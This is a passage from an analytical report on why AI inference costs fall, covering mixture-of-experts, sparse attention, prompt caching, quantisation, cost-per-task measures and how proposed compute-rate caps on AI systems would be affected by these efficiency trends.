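One token therefore takes about 74 billion operations, not counting the comparison with earlier tokens. If every expert were active, it would take 1.34 trillion, 18 times as many.

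The 18-fold figure overstates the saving, because a conventional model would not need 671 billion parameters to match DeepSeek-V3's scores. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares it with two conventional models, in which every parameter is active. Llama 3.1 405B uses 11 times as many active parameters and Qwen2.5 72B about twice as many, and DeepSeek-V3 beat both on most benchmarks. Qwen2.5 72B was the more efficient of the two, so a saving of at least 2× is the safer estimate. Some of that saving may come from better training data rather than the mixture-of-experts design.

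The saving in cost is smaller than the saving in operations, because the host has to keep all 671 billion parameters in memory and needs many simultaneous users to use the experts fully. Gundlach and colleagues found that conventional open-weight models were cheapest at the lowest GPQA Diamond scores, while mixtures of experts were cheaper at higher ones. They suggest that an expert has to be above a certain size to be useful, so dividing a small model gains little. They also warn against attributing the difference to the design, because mixtures of experts tend to be newer and may have other improvements.

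### Sparse attention and the DeepSeek-V3.2 price cut

DeepSeek-V3 saves less computation on long texts because its attention requires many operations. It has 128 heads in each of its 61 layers, and each head works with vectors of 512 numbers when the model generates text, so every earlier token adds about 16 million operations to generating each new token. Attention takes as many operations as all the active weights at around 4,600 tokens of context, and about 28 times as many at 128,000 tokens.

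In September 2025, DeepSeek changed this in an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, and kept the design in V3.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an added component, the indexer, that quickly scores every earlier token for relevance. The model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, so the number of operations in this step stops growing once the context is longer than that.

The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its total work grows with the square of the text's length, as ordinary attention's does. *IndexCache* (2026) describes the indexer as needing an order of magnitude less computation than the main attention, though it is still a significant part of the total at long contexts. If the indexer needs between a tenth and a twentieth as many operations as full attention, the new design cuts the operations for a token at position 128,000 by a factor of 7 to 10.

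The fall in cost was similar. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent*, DeepSeek reported that costs at 128,000 tokens fell about 3.5-fold for reading and 6- to 7-fold for writing. DeepSeek estimated both the old and new costs from its service on H800 chips at $2 per hour, so cheaper hardware did not contribute. It attributes the gain to both the new attention mechanism and an optimised implementation, so some of it may come from software that ran the same operations faster.

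The new model performed about as well as its predecessor, V3.1-Terminus, on benchmarks and in ratings from users who compared answers. It scored four points higher on one independent test of long texts.

DeepSeek cut its prices by more than 50% on the day it released V3.2-Exp. This is one of the clearest cases of fewer operations leading to a lower price, because the seller, chips and number of active parameters stayed the same.

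Even so, fewer operations can't explain the price cut for every customer. By the same rough calculation, operations per new token fall by half at about 10,000 tokens of context and by 75% at around 30,000. A request with 2,000 tokens of context saves nothing, because the model still attends to every token and the indexer adds work. Customers with short requests got the lower price too, so DeepSeek must have averaged the saving across users or accepted a lower margin on those customers. Its list prices earlier in the year had been well above the cost of its chips, so it could afford either.

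### Reusing stored prompt results

At each step, an AI agent resends a long record of instructions, files and earlier results, plus a little new text. A host can store the KV cache from the previous step and load it when the next request begins with the same text. The model then runs only the new tokens through its weights, though they still have to attend to the stored ones.

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in September 2026. Its off-peak prices per million tokens are $0.003 for stored input, $0.15 for new input and $0.60 for output (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Stored input is therefore priced at one-fiftieth of new input. The model uses 8 billion active parameters to read a token and 16 billion to write one.

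Suppose an agent's next step repeats 50,000 tokens, adds 1,000 new ones and produces 500. The table leaves out attention:

| | Without reuse | With reuse | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations for reading | 816 trillion | 16 trillion | 51× |
| Operations for writing | 16 trillion | 16 trillion | none |
| Total operations | 832 trillion | 32 trillion | 26× |
| Price | $0.00795 | $0.00060 | 13× |

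The price falls less than the number of operations because the customer still pays for stored tokens. DeepSeek (2026) notes that these charges often make up a large share of an agent's costs.

Very little of this saving can be part of the MIT residual. Gundlach and colleagues left stored tokens out of their GPQA Diamond costs because they were generally 20 times fewer than other tokens and each cost about a tenth as much. For the software benchmark, they used current prices for stored tokens because they had no historical ones, which would hide any fall in price. For agents, operations per task may therefore have fallen faster than the residual suggests.

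DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also reduces the operations needed to read new text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) explains that most prompt tokens pass through only the first 20 of the model's 40 layers. The model computes the cache entries for the upper layers directly from the output of the 20th, which nearly halves the operations for reading. To save storage, DeepSeek also stopped keeping one part of the cache on disk, which adds operations because the model must process a short stretch of recent text again.

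### Techniques that make the same operations cheaper

Batching saves memory reads but doesn't change the number of operations per token. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* notes that the test by Zhuang and colleagues began with eight simultaneous requests, which already share much of the cost. Savings grow fastest below about five requests, so going from a single user to a full batch would save more than the 2.6-fold reduction measured in that test.

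Memory paging makes larger batches possible. A simple server reserves enough memory for the longest answer each user might receive, and most of that space stays empty. With paging, the server divides the memory into small blocks and assigns a new one only when a conversation needs it. More conversations fit on the same chip, but each token still takes the same number of operations. That number can fall slightly if the server no longer has to discard a cache and recompute it.

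Hosts can also run prompt reading and answer writing on separate groups of chips. Arithmetic limits reading while memory limits writing, so the host can choose chips and batch sizes that suit each. The server has to send the cache from one group to the other, but the model still does the same calculations.

Quantisation lowers the cost of each operation without changing the number of operations. A model with 70 billion parameters takes about 140 billion operations per token whether its weights have 16 bits or 4. The 4-bit weights take up 35 billion bytes instead of 140 billion, so the chip reads a quarter as much memory for each pass. The arithmetic may also speed up, but only if the chip supports the shorter format. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that current chips multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers.

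Some published operation counts don't separate performing fewer operations from performing them at lower precision. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as 0.5 and a 4-bit operation as 0.25. By that measure, moving all of a model's arithmetic from 16 bits to 4 would cut the count to a quarter, even though the chip would perform the same number of multiplications.

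Speculative decoding usually increases the number of operations. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the draft has k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, one pass yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a) tokens.

In speculative decoding with five draft tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, the large model produces an average of about 3.7 tokens per pass. It processes six positions in that pass, so it performs about 1.6 times as many operations per token as in ordinary decoding, and the draft model adds more. But the large model reads its weights from memory only once for every 3.7 tokens. When memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, the extra arithmetic uses capacity that would otherwise be idle.

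A busy server has no idle capacity for checking proposed tokens. The draft component in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proposes five tokens at a time and estimates how likely the main model is to accept each. The server then adjusts how many to check based on its current load. The number of operations per token can therefore change from hour to hour for the same model and request.

| Technique | Effect on operations | Where the saving comes from |
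|---|---|---|
| Smaller model trained longer | Fewer, in proportion to size | Less arithmetic and memory reading |
| Distillation | Fewer, in proportion to size | Less arithmetic and memory reading |
| Mixture of experts | Fewer | Less arithmetic, though all weights stay in memory |
| Sparse attention | Fewer, mainly in long contexts | Less arithmetic and cache reading |
| Reuse of stored prompts | Far fewer for repeated text | Storage replaces arithmetic |
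| Batching | Unchanged | One read of the weights serves many users |
| Memory paging | Nearly unchanged | Larger batches fit in memory |
| Splitting reading from writing | Nearly unchanged | Each group of chips suits its work |
| Quantisation | Unchanged | Fewer bytes to read, sometimes faster arithmetic |
| Speculative decoding | Usually more | One read of the weights yields several tokens |

### Trends in active parameters

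Open-weight developers publish their models' active parameter counts, so researchers can track operation counts without using prices. In their earlier post, Gundlach and colleagues tracked the fewest active parameters any model had needed so far to reach each band of MMLU-Pro scores. They call this a better measure of progress in FLOP terms than their price trend. They tracked the price per parameter separately.

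The number of active parameters followed very different trends for strong and weak models. The price per parameter changed relatively little for strong models, so most of their fall in price must have come from needing fewer active parameters. This supports an algorithmic explanation for the fall in those models' prices.

The post describes the second measure as the price divided by total parameters. If so, a switch to mixtures of experts would lower the measure even if the cost per operation stayed the same, because total parameters rise while active parameters fall. This makes it more surprising that the measure hardly changed for strong models. However, the post compares the prices of old and new models on about the same date, which hides most serving gains, so it can't show that those gains were small.

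### The "Densing law"

Xiao and colleagues estimate a much faster rate. They define a model's "capability density" as its effective size divided by its actual size, where the effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 3-billion-parameter model that scores the same as a 9-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find effective sizes, they trained a series of small reference models and fitted an equation for their prediction error, or loss:

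loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A second curve converts loss into benchmark scores. Using the curves in reverse gives a model's loss from its score, and then the value of N that would produce that loss with one trillion training tokens.

Among 29 open-weight models, the record for density, or capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.3 months. An updated version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* puts the doubling time at 3.5 months. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the updated estimate is based on 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025. At the updated rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about 11-fold each year.

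Xiao and colleagues also tracked the price of matching GPT-3.5, which fell from $20 per million tokens in December 2022 to $0.075 in August 2024. The price halved every 2.6 months, faster than density doubled, and they attribute the difference to better serving systems. If operations fell in proportion to parameters, that would explain about three quarters of the price fall on a log scale. But this leaves out cheaper chips and thinner margins, which could also have contributed.

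The 11× figure is probably too high. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective size of a larger model is an extrapolation. The equation can also give enormous effective sizes for models trained on a lot of data. Because it fixes D at one trillion tokens, its second term sets a floor that no reference model could get below, however large, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens can come close to that floor. Xiao and colleagues do attribute most of the growth in density to more and better training data.

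The trend also follows only the best model to date on five older benchmarks, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have trained on the test questions. An 11-fold yearly fall in operations is also hard to reconcile with the MIT price data, in which open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond fell only 4.6× a year. Both could be true only if something else was making the benchmark more expensive to run. Longer answers could explain part of the gap, since the density study tested models before developers had trained them to reason at length. Xiao and colleagues recommend that future work measure density in inference operations instead of parameters.

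### Knowledge that does not compress

The trend seems to disappear for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) tested models on up to 1,400 questions, such as when a little-known university was founded. A model can't work out these answers by reasoning, so it has to store them. Earlier research suggests that a parameter can hold about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge.

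Across 100 open-weight models, scores at a given size rose by 0.0013 a month (95% interval −0.0004 to 0.0033). If the "Densing law" held for factual knowledge, they would have risen by 0.0129 a month.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code from an earlier version of the paper and found serious problems with other parts of the paper. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the scoring favoured small models. The flat trend held in every check they ran. They conclude that models have not improved at recalling rare facts for their size, although they have improved at the skills that ordinary benchmarks test.

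The need to store facts limits how far total parameters can shrink, but it matters less for operations. Li found that in mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41). A developer can therefore add experts to store more facts without using more operations per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also has 196 billion parameters in lookup tables and fetches a few entries for each short sequence of tokens, which takes a lot of memory but hardly any arithmetic.

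### A check within one family of models

DeepSeek's models give a rough estimate of how quickly operations have fallen recently. In the company's internal tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2 on most benchmarks, despite a 2.8-fold reduction in active parameters, from 37 billion to 13 billion.

The yearly rate depends on which date we use for the older model. V4 models were available by April 2026. The fall is about 2.2× a year if we count from December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3 with the same 37 billion active parameters, and about 6× a year if we count from the release of V3.2-Exp in September 2025. The first rate is probably too low because V3.2 was better than the original V3. The second may be too high because DeepSeek built V3.2 by continuing to train an older design.

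The next step looks even faster. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its base model is comparable to V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, in knowledge, reasoning and coding. This reduces active parameters by about 3× for writing and 6× for reading in less than half a year. These figures probably overstate the progress of the best available method, because V4-Pro was DeepSeek's largest model and may not have been the most efficient way to reach its scores.

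DeepSeek retired V4-Pro soon afterwards and began routing its requests to V4.1-Flash, at V4.1-Flash's price. An index that tracked the name "deepseek-v4-pro" would record this as a price change on an existing model, although customers were now using a different model with at most a third of the active parameters.

### What active parameters miss

V4-Pro also shows that active parameters alone can be a misleading guide to the number of operations. It has about a third more active parameters than V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it needs only 27% as many operations per generated token (converted to 8-bit operations), because its attention stores and compares far fewer entries. Context length has even less effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose operations per generated token rise by only a quarter when the context grows from 4,000 to a million tokens.

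For short questions, the number of active parameters is a good guide to the number of operations, since the weights account for most of the arithmetic. For agents with long contexts, attention and the share of text that is stored can matter more. The active parameter count also doesn't reflect rejected draft tokens or the number of tokens a model needs to finish a task.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of active parameters in their closed models, and *DeepSeek tests “sparse attention” to slash AI processing costs* notes that Western companies don't disclose how much they use sparse attention either. Estimating a model's size from its price or speed requires assumptions about hardware, batching and margins, the same factors that a study of falling prices is trying to separate.

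Factual questions avoid that problem, but the estimates are very imprecise. The earlier version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence corrected the scoring, removed the faulty questions and got about 1.5 trillion, but they regard neither number as reliable. Li's revised paper gives only broad ranges, about a factor of three in either direction.

Even an exact total parameter count would not give the number of operations, because models use different fractions of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 1 in 18 and V4-Pro about 1 in 33. Applying those ratios to the two estimates for GPT-5.5 gives 46 billion to 540 billion active parameters, a 12-fold range. This range is larger than the yearly fall in price that Gundlach and colleagues measured on GPQA Diamond, so comparing two closed models released a year apart could not show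 whether operations had fallen.

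## Whether to count per token or per completed task

Companies that keep the size of their models secret still bill by the token, so outsiders can often learn how many tokens a model used on a benchmark. For a compute rate cap, that number matters as much as operations per token. A series of token prices omits it, and so can overstate progress when newer models generate more tokens per task or understate it when they generate fewer.

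### What a token price leaves out

OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Luna at the same price per token for several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes before it answers. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a consultancy's blog post from August 2026, gives Luna's scores on an index that averages nine tests. Luna scores 33.9 at low effort, 47.0 at high effort and 50.1 at the next level up. Since the model is the same, the gain must come almost entirely from the extra tokens. A price series that pairs the score of 50.1 with Luna's token price leaves out the cost of those extra tokens.

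METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, notes that a model's score at a fixed budget is less useful when the score keeps rising at high spending. Some evaluators therefore raise the budget until the score levels off. This is a fair way to measure what a model can do but a poor way to measure what a given score costs, because the last few points may take most of the tokens.

Comparisons between open-weight and closed models have a similar problem. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* confirmed that open-weight models tend to use more tokens than closed ones on similar tasks. If an open-weight model costs a quarter as much per token but uses three times as many, the task is only 25% cheaper.

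The amount of text in a token varies because each company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. According to DoiT, a cloud-services company, Claude Opus 5 uses about 1.88 tokens per English word and GPT-5 about 1.17. Opus 5 costs $25 per million output tokens and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30. If Sol splits text the way GPT-5 does, a million words of output cost $47 from Opus and $35 from Sol, so Opus costs about a third more for the same text despite its lower price per token. DoiT also reports that Anthropic's tokenizer has produced about 30% more tokens for the same text since Opus 4.7. A model of unchanged size would therefore also need about 30% more operations to process that text.

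### The cheapest way to reach a score

Counting the cost of a whole task avoids most of these problems. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date, across different models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

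Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise how the rate varies:

| Cost of reaching a fixed score | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13× |
| Mathematics | 50% to 52% | 16× to 19× |
| Game-based puzzles | 39% to 43% | 7× to 10× |
| A newly reached score | 66% | 75× |
| The same score two years later | 32% | 4.7× |

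They suggest, as a possible explanation, that AI companies can briefly charge extra for performance that no competitor can match, until competition and technical improvement bring the price down. They don't divide the 13× between these two causes. If the explanation is right, the number of operations fell more slowly than the price in the early months. The later rate may be a better guide to technical progress, since most of the premium has probably gone by then. That rate, 4.7× a year, is almost the same as the trend the MIT study found for open-weight models, but the match could be a coincidence because the two studies use different methods and partly different benchmarks.

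Their main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. At the start of 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could reach it for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. That is about 80× a year, but it is the rate for a recently achieved score, not the average trend.

Roodman and Bye call the first model in the example o3 and date it to 31 January 2025, but OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, on that day and o3 in April. It is unclear which of the two cost $0.30.

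The end point of $0.0004 probably uses Luna's price after OpenAI's fivefold cut in late July 2026. Before the cut, Luna cost $1 per million input tokens, so $0.0004 would have bought at most 400 tokens, including the question, and fewer in practice because output tokens cost more. That would have left very little room for reasoning. If the estimate does use the new price, and if OpenAI did not change the model, about a quarter of the 725-fold fall (on a log scale) came from a price cut that did not change the number of operations.

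CatalystNeuro reports an even steeper fall. In February 2026, the cheapest model at one level of the nine-test index cost $1.22 per task, and by August a model at that level cost $0.022, a 56× fall. The same post reports a smaller fall, about 30×, over a full year. Both figures can be right only if they describe different levels of capability, so the 56× fall is an especially fast case.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate how much cheaper real work has become. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that heavily distilled models tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary added that finished work also requires retries, checking and often a person's approval, and that these costs probably fall more slowly.

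### The same mathematics score with fewer tokens

Newer models can need far fewer tokens to achieve the same result. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million, or 8.6 times fewer. Epoch AI calculates that the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold, so GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost about 2.9 times as much, which an index of token prices would have recorded as an increase.

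o4-mini ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 at low. A weaker model near its limit may use many tokens on its last few correct answers, while a stronger one gets the same number right without much reasoning. A buyer who needs this score does get the 8.6-fold reduction, but the reduction may be much smaller at a score that o4-mini could reach easily.

To find the change in operations, we would also need both models' active parameters, which OpenAI hasn't published. If attention is a small part of the work, the total falls as long as GPT-5.2 has less than 8.6 times as many active parameters as o4-mini. The token prices give a rough idea of the ratio. Suppose the cost of an operation fell by 1.3× to 1.8× a year, the range that fitted cheap models best in the hardware comparison. It would then have fallen by 1.2× to 1.5× over these eight months. The result depends on how the ratio of price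 to cost differed between the two models:

| GPT-5.2's price-to-cost ratio, compared with o4-mini's | GPT-5.2's active parameters, compared with o4-mini's | Fall in operations for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 6.8× to 8.5× | 1.0× to 1.3× |
| The same | 3.4× to 4.3× | 2.0× to 2.5× |
| Double | 1.7× to 2.1× | 4.0× to 5.0× |

If the markups were equal, the number of operations fell somewhat less than the cost and far less than the number of tokens. GPT-5.2 seems more likely to have had a higher markup than a lower one, since it was a flagship model and o4-mini was a budget one, but this is a guess. The calculation also ignores any difference in how well OpenAI could batch requests for the two models.

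Attention makes the saving larger when answers are long, because its total work grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. In the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier, where each earlier token adds about 2.6 million operations, the totals are:

| Length of answer | Operations for the weights | Operations for attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 14.0 quadrillion | 13.1 quadrillion | 27.1 quadrillion |
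| 11,600 tokens | 1.6 quadrillion | 0.2 quadrillion | 1.8 quadrillion |

The answer is 8.6 times shorter but takes 15 times fewer operations. If the original answer were 10,000 tokens long, the same proportional cut in length would reduce operations by a factor of only 9.3. The reduction would also be smaller for models with sparse attention.

Developers can shorten answers deliberately, as Epoch AI says Anthropic did when it made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models have also become better at solving problems in a single pass, without writing out any steps. Epoch AI warns that this ability may depend on larger models, which would use fewer tokens but more operations per token. GPT-5.2 may be an example, if its higher token price reflects its size.

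### Zhu's test of the price per task

Zhu tried to measure the price per task across the whole market, by multiplying each model's token price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. The regression was the same as for the per-token index. The results point in different directions, and none is distinguishable from zero:

| Period | Yearly change in log price per task | 95% interval |
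|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +0.31 | −0.61 to +1.45 |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +0.79 | −0.16 to +1.75 |
| March 2026 to July 2026 | −0.48 | −1.45 to +0.62 |

The first interval ranges from prices nearly halving each year to prices more than quadrupling each year. Zhu concludes that the data do not establish that the price per task fell at constant quality, and withdrew a result on this question that appeared in the paper's first version.

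The main reason Zhu gives is that Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply each model's count to every earlier month, so two thirds of the observations use a count from a later date. This may not matter much, because a model whose weights don't change should use about as many tokens on the same tests in 2025 as in 2026, unless its developer changes its settings.

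Missing models are probably a bigger problem. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that were ever the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data between April 2025 and July 2026. A model that set a price record in mid-2025 and left the market within a year may never have had its tokens counted. Without those models, the regression can't capture each drop in the lowest price.

A fall of 13× a year is 2.6 in logs, far outside all three intervals. As with the per-token index, this result is consistent with a fast fall among the cheapest offers, and Zhu says that the per-task series can't test Roodman's estimate.

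### Paying for wrong answers

A price per task also has to include failures. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define their measure as the expected cost of getting one correct solution. If each attempt is independent and the user can recognise a correct answer, this is

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that it is correct.

A model that costs $0.01 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.05. One that costs $0.03 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.033, so it is cheaper per correct answer despite costing three times as much per attempt. Operations per attempt can also be divided by the success rate, and a small model that fails often can use more operations per correct answer than a large one.

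Erol and colleagues define the frontier as the lowest cost-of-pass available at a given time, whether from a model or a human expert. They found that small, cheap models did most to lower it on basic arithmetic and similar tasks, large models on tasks that require a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models on complex quantitative problems. A smaller model or a shorter answer therefore doesn't always save the most money, since a long chain of reasoning that solves a hard problem can cost less than many failed short attempts.

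The MIT study quotes two yearly declines from this work, 24.5× on the MATH 500 problem set and 3.23× on the 2024 AIME competition. Both benchmarks test mathematics, but the first rate is more than seven times the second, which is a reason not to apply a single rate to every task, even within one subject.

Erol and colleagues also tested ways of getting better answers from an existing model by running it for longer. In majority voting, the model answers several times and the user keeps the most common answer. In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites its own work. The gains in accuracy rarely justified the cost. Suppose, for instance, that a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority vote of five answers is right 94% of the time but takes five times as many operations, so the operations per correct answer rise 4.2-fold.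 Real errors often repeat, which makes voting even less useful. A third method, in which the model works within a token budget, showed some promise.

Voting can still be worth paying for when the user can't tell whether an answer is right, or when a mistake is expensive. The cost of a single attempt leaves out what a more consistent model saves by needing fewer retries and less correction by people. DoiT reports that Claude Opus 4.8 kept far more of its score than GPT-5.5 when tau-bench, a test of AI agents, required success over repeated runs.

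### Why the best performance keeps getting more expensive

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks. That cost rose 3× to 18× a year, while any fixed score became 5× to 10× cheaper to reach. The estimate of the rise is imprecise because few models set records (seven on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the others). But individual cases leave little doubt that record performance can be expensive. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark, and some models now cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench Verified.

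Inference can get cheaper while a record score gets more expensive, because a higher score can take much more inference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of inference becoming ten times cheaper while one more percentage point takes 100 times as much of it. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one.

One of their regressions shows both trends at once. For the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, they estimate

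logit(score) = constant + 0.68 × years + 0.57 × log₁₀(price).

The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but only base ten is consistent with its other results. If a score of 75% costs $1 to begin with, the equation gives these prices:

| Score | Price at the start | Price a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $1.00 | $0.06 |
| 86% | $16 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $85 | $5.40 |

Every score becomes about 16 times cheaper. But a buyer who moves from 75% to 90% pays 5.4 times as much as before, and one who keeps spending $1 ends up with a score of 86%. (The fall is faster than the study's main estimate of 5.3× because this regression predicts scores from prices instead of the reverse, which gives a different slope when the data are scattered.)

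Higher spending accounts for part of the progress in record scores. On GPQA Diamond, the record improved 48% faster than the scores of the best-value models after adjusting for price. The difference was only 14% on competition mathematics and 12% on software engineering.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that rising inference costs will be a lasting burden. As Epoch AI describes his argument, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps mostly by letting the model make good use of longer outputs, so every later use of the model costs more. Ord also compares two curves that OpenAI published for o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the second slope is half as steep, matching the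 first gain through training would take about 10,000 times as much computation. A developer who wants a higher score soon would therefore do better to spend more on inference.

Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often require long outputs at first, but considers the 10,000× figure poorly supported. The published chart has only a few points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and better training methods could have made the curve steeper since then. The MIT results also fit poorly with a strong version of Ord's view. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may explain why progress in mathematics and software depended less on higher spending, because it doesn't directly make inference more expensive. However, there are too few record-setting models to tell much about how reinforcement learning and spending interact.

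Epoch AI's stronger reply is that the burden doesn't last for any particular ability. Ord's related analysis of costs includes only models that were the best available at release, so it can't show how quickly cheaper models catch up. If an AI system could first copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000, a tenfold yearly fall would cut that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Ben Cottier describes this combination of high initial costs and rapid price falls as a challenge for people who evaluate AI, because they may need to pay for very expensive tests to learn what AI will soon be able to do cheaply.

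The fall could slow before it reaches $500. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't have strong general abilities as an agent, however well its developer distils it. Once the model used for a task is that small, further savings in operations would have to come from using fewer tokens or from changes such as sparse attention.

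## How much of the price trend reaches a cap in FLOP/s

A fixed cap in FLOP/s becomes looser in practice when the same number of operations per second gets more work done. This happens when models use fewer tokens per task or fewer operations per token, however the law defines the cap. Whether the other causes of falling prices matter depends on what counts toward the cap, which differs among the few published proposals.

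No cap in FLOP/s is in force. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked US executive order concern the operations used to train a model and impose no duties on inference.

### Aguirre's definition and figures

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants hard caps to stop AI from becoming too powerful or operating too quickly. He mainly wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than a large group of top human experts, and he thinks limiting both total operations and their rate would probably do so. He expects caps to be less effective against human-level systems. He calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" that, unless it were quite low, probably wouldn't stop AI capable of serious social disruption.

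The definition of the rate is in *Keep the Future Human*'s *Appendixes*. It starts from one output of an AI system and counts every operation whose result could have changed that output. The count includes every model and program involved, so ten copies of a model that check each other's work share one total. The rate is then

inference compute rate = operations added to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs.

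Training operations belong to the total for both outputs, so they cancel out unless the model keeps training in between.

For a single network running steadily, Aguirre suggests using the total speed of the cluster that runs it as a shortcut. The result can be very different from the rate under the definition if the cluster serves, for example, a million unrelated conversations. The operations for one user normally can't change another user's answer, so under the definition each conversation has its own rate. For a model with 37 billion active parameters writing 50 tokens per second, that rate is about 3.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, far below the cap of 10²⁰. The shortcut gives a single rate for the whole service, which could be a million times higher.

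"Total speed" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the operations per second that the chips perform or the number they could perform at their rated peak. Aguirre's hardware rule clearly uses capacity, since it would require a tightly connected cluster "capable of" 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. His prohibition on any model that exceeds 10²⁰ FLOP/s in inference reads more like a limit on operations performed.

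Two of Aguirre's footnotes compare these speeds with human performance. In one, he estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to process text as fast as a person, based on 560 trillion operations per token for GPT-4 and seven tokens per second. The 560 trillion is almost certainly a slip for 560 billion. At two operations per active parameter, 560 trillion would require 280 trillion active parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Aguirre cites for GPT-4's training would have been enough for only 12 billion tokens, a tiny amount of text. With 280 billion active parameters, they would have been enough for 12 trillion tokens.

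The corrected rate is about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. A cap of 10²⁰ would therefore allow about 25 million streams of GPT-4 text at human speed, instead of the 10,000 to 100,000 that Aguirre's range implies. That thousandfold difference is as large as six years of efficiency gains at 3.2× a year.

The other footnote concerns OpenAI's o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Aguirre estimates that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² operations on a puzzle that a person solves in 10 to 100 seconds, so matching human speed would take about 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the level of the cap. This estimate looks reasonable as an upper figure. At $2 per H100-hour, the $3,000 that OpenAI spent on each puzzle would have paid for 5.4 × 10²¹ operations at peak speed. Chips run below their peak in practice, so o3 probably performed fewer.

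### Other limits stated in FLOP/s

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only two, Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*, set an outright limit in FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and require a licence above 10¹⁷.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a campaign group's brief on US regulation, proposes the same licensing level. It would apply to cloud providers and data centres "operating above" 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which could again mean either performance or capacity. The brief doesn't propose an upper limit on speed.

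The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with a much lower threshold of 16 "H100-equivalents" per cluster (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). Inspectors would monitor any cluster above that threshold, but the threshold doesn't limit how fast an AI system may run.

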